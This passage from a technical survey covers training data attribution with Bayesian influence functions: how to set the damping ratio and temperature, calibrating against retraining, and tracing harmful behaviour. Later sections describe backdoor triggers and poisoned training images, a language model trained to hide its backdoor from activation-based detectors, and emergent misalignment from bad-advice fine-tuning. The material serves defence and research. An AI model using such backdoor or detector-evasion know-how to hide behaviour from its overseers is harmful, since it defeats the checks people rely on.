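| Single retraining | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.1 | C, A, B |
| Average retraining | 0.12 | 3.00 | −2.88 | B, A, C |
| Local update (one gradient step) | 12 | 3 | 9 | A, C, B |
| Posterior response (damping ratio 50) | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.021 | A, B, C |

The top row adds invented random errors of 0.9, −4.0 and 5.0 to the averages below it, and another seed would give a different order. The order in the bottom row depends on the damping ratio. It matches the order from average retraining at small ratios and the order from the local update at very large ones.

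### How much noise training adds

Random seeds can hide the effect of a single example almost completely. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without each training image. They used ten runs for each training set and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether each training image had an effect on each test image that stood out from the noise. A high p-value means that chance alone could easily explain the measured effect:

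| Network | Training data | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | Digits | Batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | Digits | Initial weights | 0.331 |
| Three-layer convolutional | Digits | Batch order | 0.370 |
| Vision transformer | Digits | Batch order | 0.786 |
| Two-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 |

If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5. Averages above 0.5 suggest the p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. Still, the noise clearly grew with the complexity of the network, and varying the initial weights added more noise than varying the batch order. Only a few pairs of images had a consistent effect.

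None of the attribution methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested predicted the average effect of retraining. Influence function scores did correlate with the effect of a local update, one additional training step on the example being scored. However, ten runs may be too few to measure the average effect of retraining accurately, so we can't tell from this test whether the scores or the measurements were inaccurate.

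### Predicting a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes training noise in the quantity being estimated. Because initial weights and batches are random, training produces a distribution of models, and therefore a distribution of the query's loss. The paper defines an example's distributional influence as the difference between this distribution with and without the example. One can measure the difference in the mean (average retraining), the difference in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

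The choice of measure changes which subsets of the training data rank as most influential. In a fuller version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by their measured influence in two small networks. About half of the subsets in the top tenth by change in mean were also in the top tenth by Wasserstein distance. Only 8% in one network and 11% in the other were also in the top tenth by change in variance, which is about what chance would produce. The BIF describes only the change in mean. The corresponding score for the variance is a three-way covariance in which the query's loss appears twice.

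To predict the distribution without retraining, they use unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small reduction in an example's weight changes the model at every training step. Take a direction with curvature λ, a learning rate h and an example whose gradient g stays constant. If r is the displacement per unit of removed weight, each step of full-batch training changes it to

r ← (1 − hλ)r + hg

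Starting from zero, the displacement after T steps is

r = (g/λ)(1 − (1 − hλ)ᵀ)

where the raised T is an exponent. With a stable learning rate, r approaches g/λ as training continues, which is the classical influence function in one direction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on non-convex losses. If training converges to a local minimum, r converges to the classical influence function, apart from a component along perfectly flat directions. The loss needn't have a unique optimum.

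The theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace and training to approach the minimum quickly enough. The example's gradient must have no component along perfectly flat directions, and the curvature in all other directions must stay above some positive value. That value can be so small that training wouldn't converge within a realistic run. At a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with a curvature of 0.00001 takes about ten million steps to converge.

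A second theorem applies when trained models follow a posterior at inverse temperature β, without localization. As the temperature approaches zero, shifting every sampled model by its classical influence turns this posterior into the one without the example as well as any small shift can, to leading order. The theorem requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum. This holds if the model can fit every example perfectly, but it can fail if equally good models make different trade-offs between examples.

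In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 with the results of retraining late in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed each of four training examples in turn and retrained with 500 seeds. The predictions of unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the results of individual runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 when the results were averaged over hundreds of seeds. Single examples therefore have measurable effects on average. But the test covers only four examples and one query, and it used unrolled differentiation, which takes more compute than influence functions.

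Another experiment used ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The researchers removed 5,000 of the 50,000 images, choosing them either separately for each seed or by the average scores of all ten models. Retraining without the images on the shared list gave higher accuracy on average. They argue that influence functions must therefore predict the average result of retraining better than the result of a single run, since accurate scores for each seed would have done at least as well as the averaged scores. A simpler explanation may be that averaging ten noisy scores reduces their errors. Either way, anyone using the BIF to predict the average result should consider averaging it over several trained models.

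### Training length as damping

Real training runs stop long before the flattest directions converge. The formula for r then behaves roughly like

g / (λ + 1/(hT))

so finite training acts like a damping ratio of 1/(hT), one divided by the learning rate times the number of steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also notes that unrolling gives a smaller influence than the classical formula along directions of low curvature.

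In the three-example model, 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 correspond to a damping ratio of 50, and A ranks highest. After 5,000 steps the ratio is 0.2 and B ranks highest. This suggests calculating the damping ratio from the length of the training run when predicting the effect of retraining.

The rule gives much smaller ratios than BIF users have chosen. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained their digit classifier for 1,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.03. Their momentum of 0.9 makes the effective learning rate about ten times as large, so the rule gives a ratio of about 0.002. Kreer and colleagues used a ratio of 50 in their CIFAR-10 test, which corresponds to 20 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. By this measure, their setting approximates a brief local update better than a full retraining. The rule is only approximate, because gradients and curvature change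 during training, especially early on.

Evidence from classical influence functions also favours small ratios. Wang and colleagues, whose study of inverse-Hessian solvers found that low-curvature directions are essential, started with only the directions whose curvature was above 0.1 and lowered that threshold in steps to 0.00001. The LDS rose substantially on two image datasets as they included flatter directions. A damping ratio of 50 reduces the weight of even a direction with a curvature of 0.1 to 0.2% of its undamped value.

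Stopping such a solver early, after J steps of size a, adds damping of about 1/(aJ), the same expression as for a training run. For example, stopping after 200 steps of size 0.1 adds 0.05, which is 500 times the 0.0001 that Wang and colleagues set in this test. Their own solver, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC's approximate curvature to speed up progress along flat directions and usually converges within 200 steps.

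The ASTRA results also cast doubt on an earlier comparison, in which Kreer and colleagues found a near tie between EK-FAC and the BIF on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. With the same type of network and dataset, influence functions computed with ASTRA and averaged over several models reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, so the near tie may have occurred because EK-FAC performs poorly on this network, not because a ratio of 50 works well. However, the two groups calculate the LDS differently, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

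### What γ means for the present model

A larger damping ratio can be right if the aim isn't to predict retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* divides the gap between influence functions and a single retraining into five parts. Three arise because influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining. They start from the trained weights, penalize moving away from them, and treat the current model as fully trained even if it isn't. The other two are errors from the linear approximation and the solver. Across all the tasks in the paper, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

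The paper therefore proposes another target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one combines the two penalties described earlier, on changes in the weights and in the predictions, and slightly raises the removed example's loss. The table shows how well influence functions ranked the effects of removing 20 random examples on the test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits:

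| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later used this target for language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the original method's unrealistic assumptions.

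The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch have two possible explanations. Influence functions may estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch, or noise may have hidden a real correlation, since the experiment used only one retraining run for each removed example. If noise is the whole explanation, averaging over many seeds should reveal the correlation. The 500-seed experiment supports this for unrolled differentiation in one small network, but it didn't test damped influence functions.

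In the PBRF, the damping ratio sets the penalty for moving the weights, which gives γ a meaning of its own. In the three-example model with n = 1,000, removing B moves the weights by 0.003 along the flat direction without damping, but by only 0.00006 at a ratio of 50. The paper compares the penalty to taking a limited number of gradient steps from the trained weights. Someone planning a short fine-tuning run to correct the current model could therefore set the ratio to 1/(hT), using the run's learning rate h and length T. A ratio far too large for predicting retraining may work well for this purpose.

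### Could the spread of retrained models set the temperature?

These arguments concern the damping ratio and don't determine nβ. One could choose nβ by matching the copies' spread to that of retrained models, as in coverage calibration, but using models retrained on the same data with different seeds. If the retrained models were draws from the posterior, the covariance identity would give the average effect of slightly reducing an example's weight.

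There is a theory of how widely SGD spreads. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that SGD with a constant learning rate h and batches of m examples eventually wanders around a minimum in an approximately Gaussian cloud. Its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (h/m)C

where C is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch widens the cloud, as a higher temperature would. They also derive the learning rate that brings the cloud closest to a given posterior. Rearranging their formula gives the closest inverse temperature for a given learning rate:

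nβ = 2md / (h tr(C))

where d is the number of weights. With batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 and an average gradient variance of 0.01 per weight, nβ is 2 million. Doubling the batch size doubles it.

But the closest posterior can still be a poor match. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD behaves like Langevin sampling only if the gradient noise is constant and equally strong in every direction. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the gradient noise covariance C equals the Hessian H at the optimum. The covariance of SGD's iterates is then Σ = (h/2m)I, so they spread equally in every direction, whatever the curvature.

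In the three-example model, the loss covariances across such runs would be proportional to 12 for A, 3 for B and 9 for C. But removing each example would change the average query loss in proportion to 0.12, 3.00 and −2.88 respectively, because removal moves the cloud's centre by H⁻¹ times the example's gradient. A localized posterior with β = 0 and γ = 2m/h would match the spread of the runs exactly and still rank the examples incorrectly. The covariance identity requires models to be distributed in proportion to exp(−nβL) times a fixed prior, and a matching spread doesn't guarantee this.

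Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues provide broader evidence in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that trained networks resemble posterior samples. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, usually stopping as soon as a network classified every training example correctly, and counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on the test set. These frequencies correlated closely with posterior probabilities estimated from Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The correlation held for several architectures and for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, with small differences that depended on the optimizer and batch size.

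The result supports the general comparison but doesn't determine β. The posterior in that study includes only functions that fit every training label, so it has no temperature to adjust. It also covers all such functions, while a localized posterior stays near one model. The posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the correlation could be high even if each probability were off by 20%. Removing one training example may change a probability by much less than that.

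Three features of real training further weaken the case for matching spreads:

- Finite training: many runs lower the learning rate to nearly zero, which shrinks the cloud around each minimum and sends the matching nβ towards infinity. Runs with different seeds still end in different places, and a localized posterior could imitate this variation only by spreading too widely around one model.
- Adaptive optimizers: suppose two weights don't interact and have gradient variances of 1 and 100. Under plain SGD, their matching values of nβ differ by a factor of 100. Adam divides each gradient by roughly its typical size, which reduces the factor to 10 but doesn't remove it. Mandt and colleagues show that the best adjustment divides by the variance instead.
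- Singular models: the theory assumes positive curvature and gradient noise in every direction. The ResNet-9 in the CIFAR-10 test has far more weights than training images, so batch noise can't push it along most directions, but the localized posterior spreads along all of them.

### The cost and limits of calibration

Comparing the scores directly with the effects of retraining is safer. A grid of five damping ratios and four values of nβ requires 20 sampler runs, but all of them can be checked against the same retrained models. Retraining usually takes the most compute. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the language model GPT-2 to measure the effects of 100 subsets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 models on each of 20 subsets and another 50 on the full data.

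Calibrating on single examples would take far more retraining runs than calibrating on groups. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and removing one example changes its average by 0.001. Measuring this change with a standard error of half its size takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If removing 100 examples together changes the loss by 0.1, two runs with the group and two without it give the same relative precision. Calibration therefore has to use groups, and it relies on the effects of single examples adding up. One should also hold back some groups to test the chosen setting, because the best of 20 results will look better than it is.

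The calibrated values are specific to the sampler used. The best γ may partly correct for chains that are too short, so a longer chain would require a new calibration. The values also may not transfer from a small model to a large one, since curvature and training length both affect the best ratio. Where retraining takes too much compute, the rule 1/(hT) at least adjusts for the length of the run.

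Retraining can also fail to reproduce the behaviour that prompted the investigation. Suppose a model behaves harmfully, but only one in 20 models trained on the same data does so. The average effect of retraining then mostly reflects models without the behaviour. Settings that predict this average well could still be poor at identifying which examples sustain the behaviour in the original model.

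## Which settings are defensible when tracing harmful behaviour?

Retraining tests usually average over many queries and many subsets of the data. A developer tracing a harmful behaviour has only one behaviour to explain. The model may rarely show it, and a handful of training examples may be enough to cause it. Mistakes are also more serious, because if the top-ranked examples are the wrong ones, the developer deletes useful data, leaves the cause in place and may blame a supplier whose data did no harm.

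### Detecting backdoors with strong localization

Keenan and colleagues use Bayesian influence scores to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. They assume the defender has the trained model and some trusted examples, but not the training data. A sampler uses clean data to make altered copies of the model. The defender records each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on a new input, using the original model's predictions as labels. If the model processes the new input in its usual way, the input's loss should rise and fall with the losses of similar trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the output.

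The proposed explanation for why this works is based on curvature. Changing the weights along a sharp direction changes the loss on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor that relied on such directions would disturb ordinary predictions, and routine testing would probably expose it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore rely mostly on flat directions, and the gradients of triggered inputs should have little in common with those of trusted examples. In a small image classifier, the 208 sharpest of about 12,500 eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the squared gradient length of clean images. For triggered images, reaching 90% took the sharpest 1,605. The backdoor used flatter directions, but most of its gradient still lay in the sharpest eighth of all directions.

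The argument applies to behaviours that ordinary inputs never trigger. It is weaker for a model that gives harmful advice on everyday questions, because the harmful mechanism and the ordinary one respond to the same inputs.

Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that reduces the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points but also lowers accuracy by 4 points gets 0.93. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the average ratings fell to 0.63 for their method and 0.59 for the best existing defence.

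On backdoored language models, the method ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98% of the time (an AUROC of at least 0.98). It also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that inspect internal activations.

The experiments used nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000 for images, and nβ = 10 and γ = 50,000 for language models. These settings give damping ratios of 100 and 5,000, and the second is 30 times the largest ratio in the attribution work described earlier. The researchers also varied nβ from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 10 to 100,000 on one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. All versions of the method performed well when γ was above 1,000, so strong localization did not visibly hurt performance.

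Weak localization was less reliable for some versions, perhaps because the chains were too short. At the step size of the main image experiments, plain SGLD takes 200 steps to relax in flat directions when γ = 10,000 and 200,000 steps when γ = 10. The chains had 2,000 steps, but they used a preconditioned sampler, which changes these relaxation times.

### Why the source could still stay hidden

Flagging an anomalous input doesn't identify the training examples behind it, because detection requires only that triggered inputs correlate less with trusted data than clean inputs do. Tracing requires the poisoned examples to score higher than every ordinary example that also affects the query.

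The earlier three-example model shows the difference. Let the query, with gradient (3, 1), be a triggered image. Let A, with gradient (4, 0), be an ordinary image of the class that the backdoor produces, and let B, with gradient (0, 3), be a poisoned image. A trusted image with the same gradient as A has a correlation of 1 with a clean input whose gradient is (3, 0), whatever the damping ratio. Its correlation with the triggered image is always lower:

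| Damping ratio | Correlation of trusted image with triggered image | Loss covariance of A × nβ | Loss covariance of B × nβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.109 | 0.273 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |

Good detection results at large γ don't show that large γ is safe for tracing. Tracing already fails at a ratio of 50, where the ordinary image outranks the poisoned one, even though detection still works at 5,000 if the sampler can distinguish 0.95 from 1.

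The failure depends on how much the triggered image has in common with ordinary ones. If its gradient were (0.3, 1), the poisoned image would rank first at every ratio. An experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests that real backdoors can be closer to this case. When they replaced 5% of the trusted set with images containing the same trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Using images with a different trigger hardly changed it. The triggered inputs presumably correlated with the contaminating images, even at a damping ratio of 100. Tracing depends on this correlation. But the model had not trained on those images, and the experiment didn't rank them against ordinary ones.

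As shown earlier, a pattern that appears in few examples adds little curvature to the average loss. Rare causes therefore lie in flatter directions, where strong localization reduces measured influence the most.

### Removing known data and trying to recover it

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well classical influence methods trace an ability to its training data. They chose a property that a language model can learn, such as a grammatical rule, and separated out the training sentences that contain it. They then trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. If only the first model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, those training sentences were a plausible source of the ability. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a query came from that source.

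The share of the top ten training examples that contained the tested property varied greatly by property. For the largest model trained on general text, it was up to 86% for quantifiers after "there are", but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". Simple word matching found the sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, so tests of attribution methods should include it as a baseline. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities.

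Even when the figure is low, the remaining sentences may be relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn about "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten examples mentioned only one entity, such as Paris without France. This matters for blame because a supplier's document may support a behaviour without containing anything that resembles it. The paper warns that influence functions may lead to "unwarranted blame" or the removal of the wrong data.

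Gradient similarity, which the BIF approaches as the damping ratio becomes very large, was consistently the weakest of the three methods. This is evidence against very strong localization when the cause is a specific pattern in pretraining data. The evidence is limited because the researchers used one random seed per model size and didn't tune the methods' settings.

Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its length, which raises the weight of a single mention in a short text. BIF correlations also cancel gradient length, so they may rank such fragments high for the same reason.

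### Choosing the query

The choice of query can change which training examples appear responsible as much as the settings can. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared two queries for fine-tuned language models: the loss on a particular output, and the strength of an internal direction associated with a trait such as being "evil". The two sets of influence scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 in three of four datasets, and were less similar in the fourth.

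In one case, the model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy. The output query returned training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the trait query returned data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Retraining without the data that ranked highest for the trait also reduced the trait more than filtering by the output query did.

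The covariance identity holds for any suitable function of the weights, so a BIF user can replace the query's loss with the strength of a trait without drawing new samples of the weights. This reverses the meaning of the sign, because giving more weight to an example that supports a harmful behaviour lowers the loss on a harmful response but raises the strength of the harmful trait.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the loss on a harmless answer from the loss on the harmful answer to the same prompt. Suppose example X has a loss covariance of 0.05 with both answers, while example Y has 0.03 with the harmful answer and zero with the harmless one. Ranking by the harmful answer alone puts X first. Ranking by the difference puts Y first, with 0.03 against zero for X, because X helps the model answer prompts of this kind without favouring the harmful answer. Sindlinger and colleagues found this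 kind of contrast essential for two of their four grammatical properties.

The query can be the complexity of a learned solution instead of a loss on an output. Wang and Murfet trained small models on a bracket-matching task that two different algorithms solve perfectly on the training data. They estimated how each training example affects the complexity of each solution. Reweighting the data according to these estimates changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. This kind of query could suit a harmful behaviour that never shows up in the training loss.

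### Tracing misaligned behaviour to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Word matching is a poor guide to which training examples are responsible, because they may have no topic in common with the harmful answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses attribution to examine whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful outputs that appear after fine-tuning.

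Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, then removed 20% of the data and retrained 12 models for each filter:

| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
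| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, so the ranking reflected differences that a label of good or bad would miss. In a second experiment, half the advice was good. WildGuard identified the bad advice more accurately than EK-FAC, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917, yet filtering by EK-FAC worked at least as well. A method's accuracy at detecting known bad data therefore does not always show how well it finds the examples that most affect the model's behaviour.

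Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC in this setting. If the first-order formula is reasonably accurate, the damping ratio may matter little for emergent misalignment, although it seems to matter for grammar and facts learned in pretraining. One possible reason is that the behaviour is broad and doesn't depend on a rare direction. Another is that these fine-tuning runs were short, and the rule 1/(hT) gives larger ratios for shorter runs. The researchers also compressed the gradients, which could make the two methods' results more similar.

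The most influential examples differed between models, and filtering a model's data worked less well with another model's scores than with its own. An investigation should therefore compute scores on the model that showed the behaviour.

Low-influence examples were not harmless. Training on only 5% of the data produced misalignment rates of up to 60% or about 20%, depending on the selection. Many examples can evidently stand in for one another, and this makes removal a hard test to pass. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, shows how hard. He mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with equally many harmless ones, then either deleted or corrected a fixed random quarter of the bad ones:

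| Treatment of the selected bad examples | Misaligned answers, 25% selected | Misaligned answers, 50% selected |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Deleted | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the bad advice had no effect distinguishable from zero across three training seeds, even though the advice was clearly harmful. This is partly because all models trained for the same number of steps, so the remaining examples appeared more often. Bad advice fell from 50% of the mixture to 43%, which reduced the model's exposure to it by only about 14%. A removal test that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that the removed examples were harmless.

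Epifano also cites Lee et al. (2026), who tested attribution on seven behaviours that OLMo 3 acquired in fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the documents that attribution ranked highest was no better than removing random ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* likewise notes that influence estimates often correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering and reweighting in language models.

The cause may also be smaller than a training example. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored each token of the medical advice by how much fine-tuning raised its likelihood. In one model, the high scores clustered on expressions of unwarranted certainty rather than on medical vocabulary. Ignoring the loss on high-scoring tokens in a fresh fine-tuning run cut misalignment by a factor of 23 in one model and 36 in another, while ignoring the same number of random tokens changed nothing. If hundreds of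 examples share a harmful tone, ranking whole examples attributes only a small part of the behaviour to each one.

These tests of emergent misalignment show what a good attribution method should achieve, but none of them used the BIF, so they can't show which β and γ would achieve it.

### Scores that guided a change in the data

*Patterning in Practice* used posterior covariances, with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, to correct a reward model that preferred long, heavily formatted answers even when they were wrong. For each of 74,508 training pairs, the researchers estimated how extra weight would change the loss on benchmark comparisons where style favours the right answer and on those where it favours the wrong one. They calculated weights that should raise the first loss and lower the second, then retrained the model with them. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on the comparisons where style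 favours the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%.

In the comparisons where style favoured the right answer, the change lowered accuracy by 44.1 percentage points on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a much shorter refusal. The new weights for these pairs averaged only 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the original improvement remained.

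This is a good template for an investigation because the researchers stated a suspected cause and then changed only that. It was an easier case than most, since their own reweighting had caused the problem and they knew every weight. The success supports the chosen β and γ for this purpose, but the paper compares no other values, so a different setting might have worked as well or better.

### Four ways to choose the settings

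One option is to use the same default settings for every investigation, which prevents investigators from trying different settings until they get the result they want. But as earlier sections showed, the same β and γ have different effects on models with different curvature, loss scales or training lengths, so a default can give results that are reproducible but wrong.

Another option is to choose the settings with the best LDS. Lee and colleagues did something similar in their toy model, after narrowing the range to settings that gave roughly the right learning coefficient, which is known from theory for such networks. This approach works if the retraining test measures the effect under investigation. An average over general queries can hide a failure on the harmful one. For example, if a setting raises the rank correlation by 0.001 on each of 999 ordinary queries and lowers it from 0.5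 to zero on the harmful query, the average over all 1,000 still rises by about 0.0005.

Choosing the settings that best recover a planted cause is closer to the task of tracing harmful behaviour. The developer adds examples that produce a known behaviour, trains a copy of the model and checks whether attribution finds them. However, the result depends on which examples are planted. If they share rare words with the query, almost any method will find them. If they are more numerous than the real cause or have a stronger effect, some settings will pass the test but miss the real cause. The career-advice experiments also showed that recovering labelled examples well doesn't guarantee predicting their effect well.

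Reporting results across a range of settings shows where they disagree. But if the range is too wide, no conclusion will hold at every setting, and a very narrow range may not rule any out. The most defensible policy is therefore to set the range in advance, based on the purpose of the investigation, remove any settings that fail a test with planted examples, and then check the remaining conclusions by retraining the model.

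### A procedure, applied to A, B and C

The procedure below is an original proposal. In the three-example model, a low query loss again means that the harmful behaviour is likely.

The developer first states the estimand, because the four estimands described earlier can rank the same data differently. Suppose one developer plans to train a replacement model for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and another plans to correct the current model with 20 steps at the same rate. The rule 1/(hT) gives a damping ratio of 10 for the first and 50 for the second. Each approximate value can serve as the centre of a range.

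The statement should also specify whether other examples gain weight when one loses it. If the total weight stays fixed, the appropriate score is the query's covariance with ℓᵢ − L, the example's loss minus the average loss, which *Patterning in Practice* uses. This subtracts the average loss covariance from every score. Covariances of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.02, 0 and −0.02, so the ranking stays the same but the signs can change. The subtraction also removes the part of the curvature term shared by all examples, which can otherwise make nearly every example look helpful.

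Next, the developer fixes the query, the choice between covariance and correlation, and a grid of settings before seeing any scores. Epifano fixed his comparisons, statistical tests and main judge in this way. Here the grid runs from about a third of the central damping ratio to three times its value:

| Purpose | Damping ratio | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a replacement | 3 | 0.117 | 0.750 | −0.633 |
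| Train a replacement | 10 | 0.109 | 0.273 | −0.164 |
| Train a replacement | 30 | 0.092 | 0.097 | −0.004 |
| Correct the present model | 15 | 0.104 | 0.188 | −0.083 |
| Correct the present model | 50 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Correct the present model | 150 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

The scores are loss covariances multiplied by nβ. For a replacement model, B ranks first and C appears to suppress the behaviour at every ratio. For a correction, A ranks first at two of the three ratios and C's score changes sign. A real grid should also include at least two values of nβ at each ratio, because the curvature term can change signs even when the ratio stays fixed. The model can't show this because it specifies no curvature for the individual losses.

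The developer then checks the chains with the diagnostics described earlier and repeats each run with new random noise to see how much the list changes by chance. If two runs at the same setting share only six of their top ten examples, an overlap of six between different settings isn't evidence that the list is sensitive to β or γ. At a ratio of 30, B's lead over A is only 5%, which a few hundred draws probably wouldn't be enough to confirm.

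The report should state how often each example ranks near the top and how often it keeps its sign. The first developer can name B as the leading suspect, with the caveat that A nearly ties with it at the upper limit. The second can name A as the leading suspect at the central setting, but has no basis for a claim about C. Agreement across the grid shows that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of settings within the grid, but the result could still be wrong because all the runs share the same model, query and sampler.

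Planting a known cause in the training data can reveal such a shared error. Suppose the planted cause has gradient (0, 2), so it acts in the same direction as B but more weakly. It ranks above A only at ratios below 18.8, so the first developer would drop the setting of 30. A stronger planted cause, with gradient (0, 6), would rank above A up to a ratio of 98 and would wrongly reassure the second developer. The planted causes should therefore vary in strength and number, including some as rare as the suspected cause, and word matching and gradient similarity should serve as baselines. This step has the least evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues show that the method is practical for classical influence functions, but the studies discussed here don't test how β and γ affect the BIF's recovery of planted training data.

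Finally, the developer changes the suspected data and retrains. At a damping ratio of 10, removing B from a set of 1,000 training examples would raise the query's average loss by only about 0.0003, which differences between seeds could easily hide. The developer should therefore remove a group of similar suspects, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing equally many random examples. A second control should remove examples chosen by a method that needs less compute, to show whether the BIF improved on it. If the behaviour appears in only a few retrained models, the developer should measure how often it appears as well as its average strength.

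If the dataset contains a near copy of B, removing B alone may change little, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the ranking failed. Correcting the suspects gives a second test, since the corrected examples counteract any bad ones that remain. But a correction also adds good data. Epifano found that deleting the bad rows and adding correct answers to other medical questions lowered misalignment to 23.1%, a drop that accounts for more than half of the improvement from deletion to correction. A developer who corrects B should therefore also give a control group the same number of good answers to unrelated prompts of the same kind, and attribute only the difference to B.
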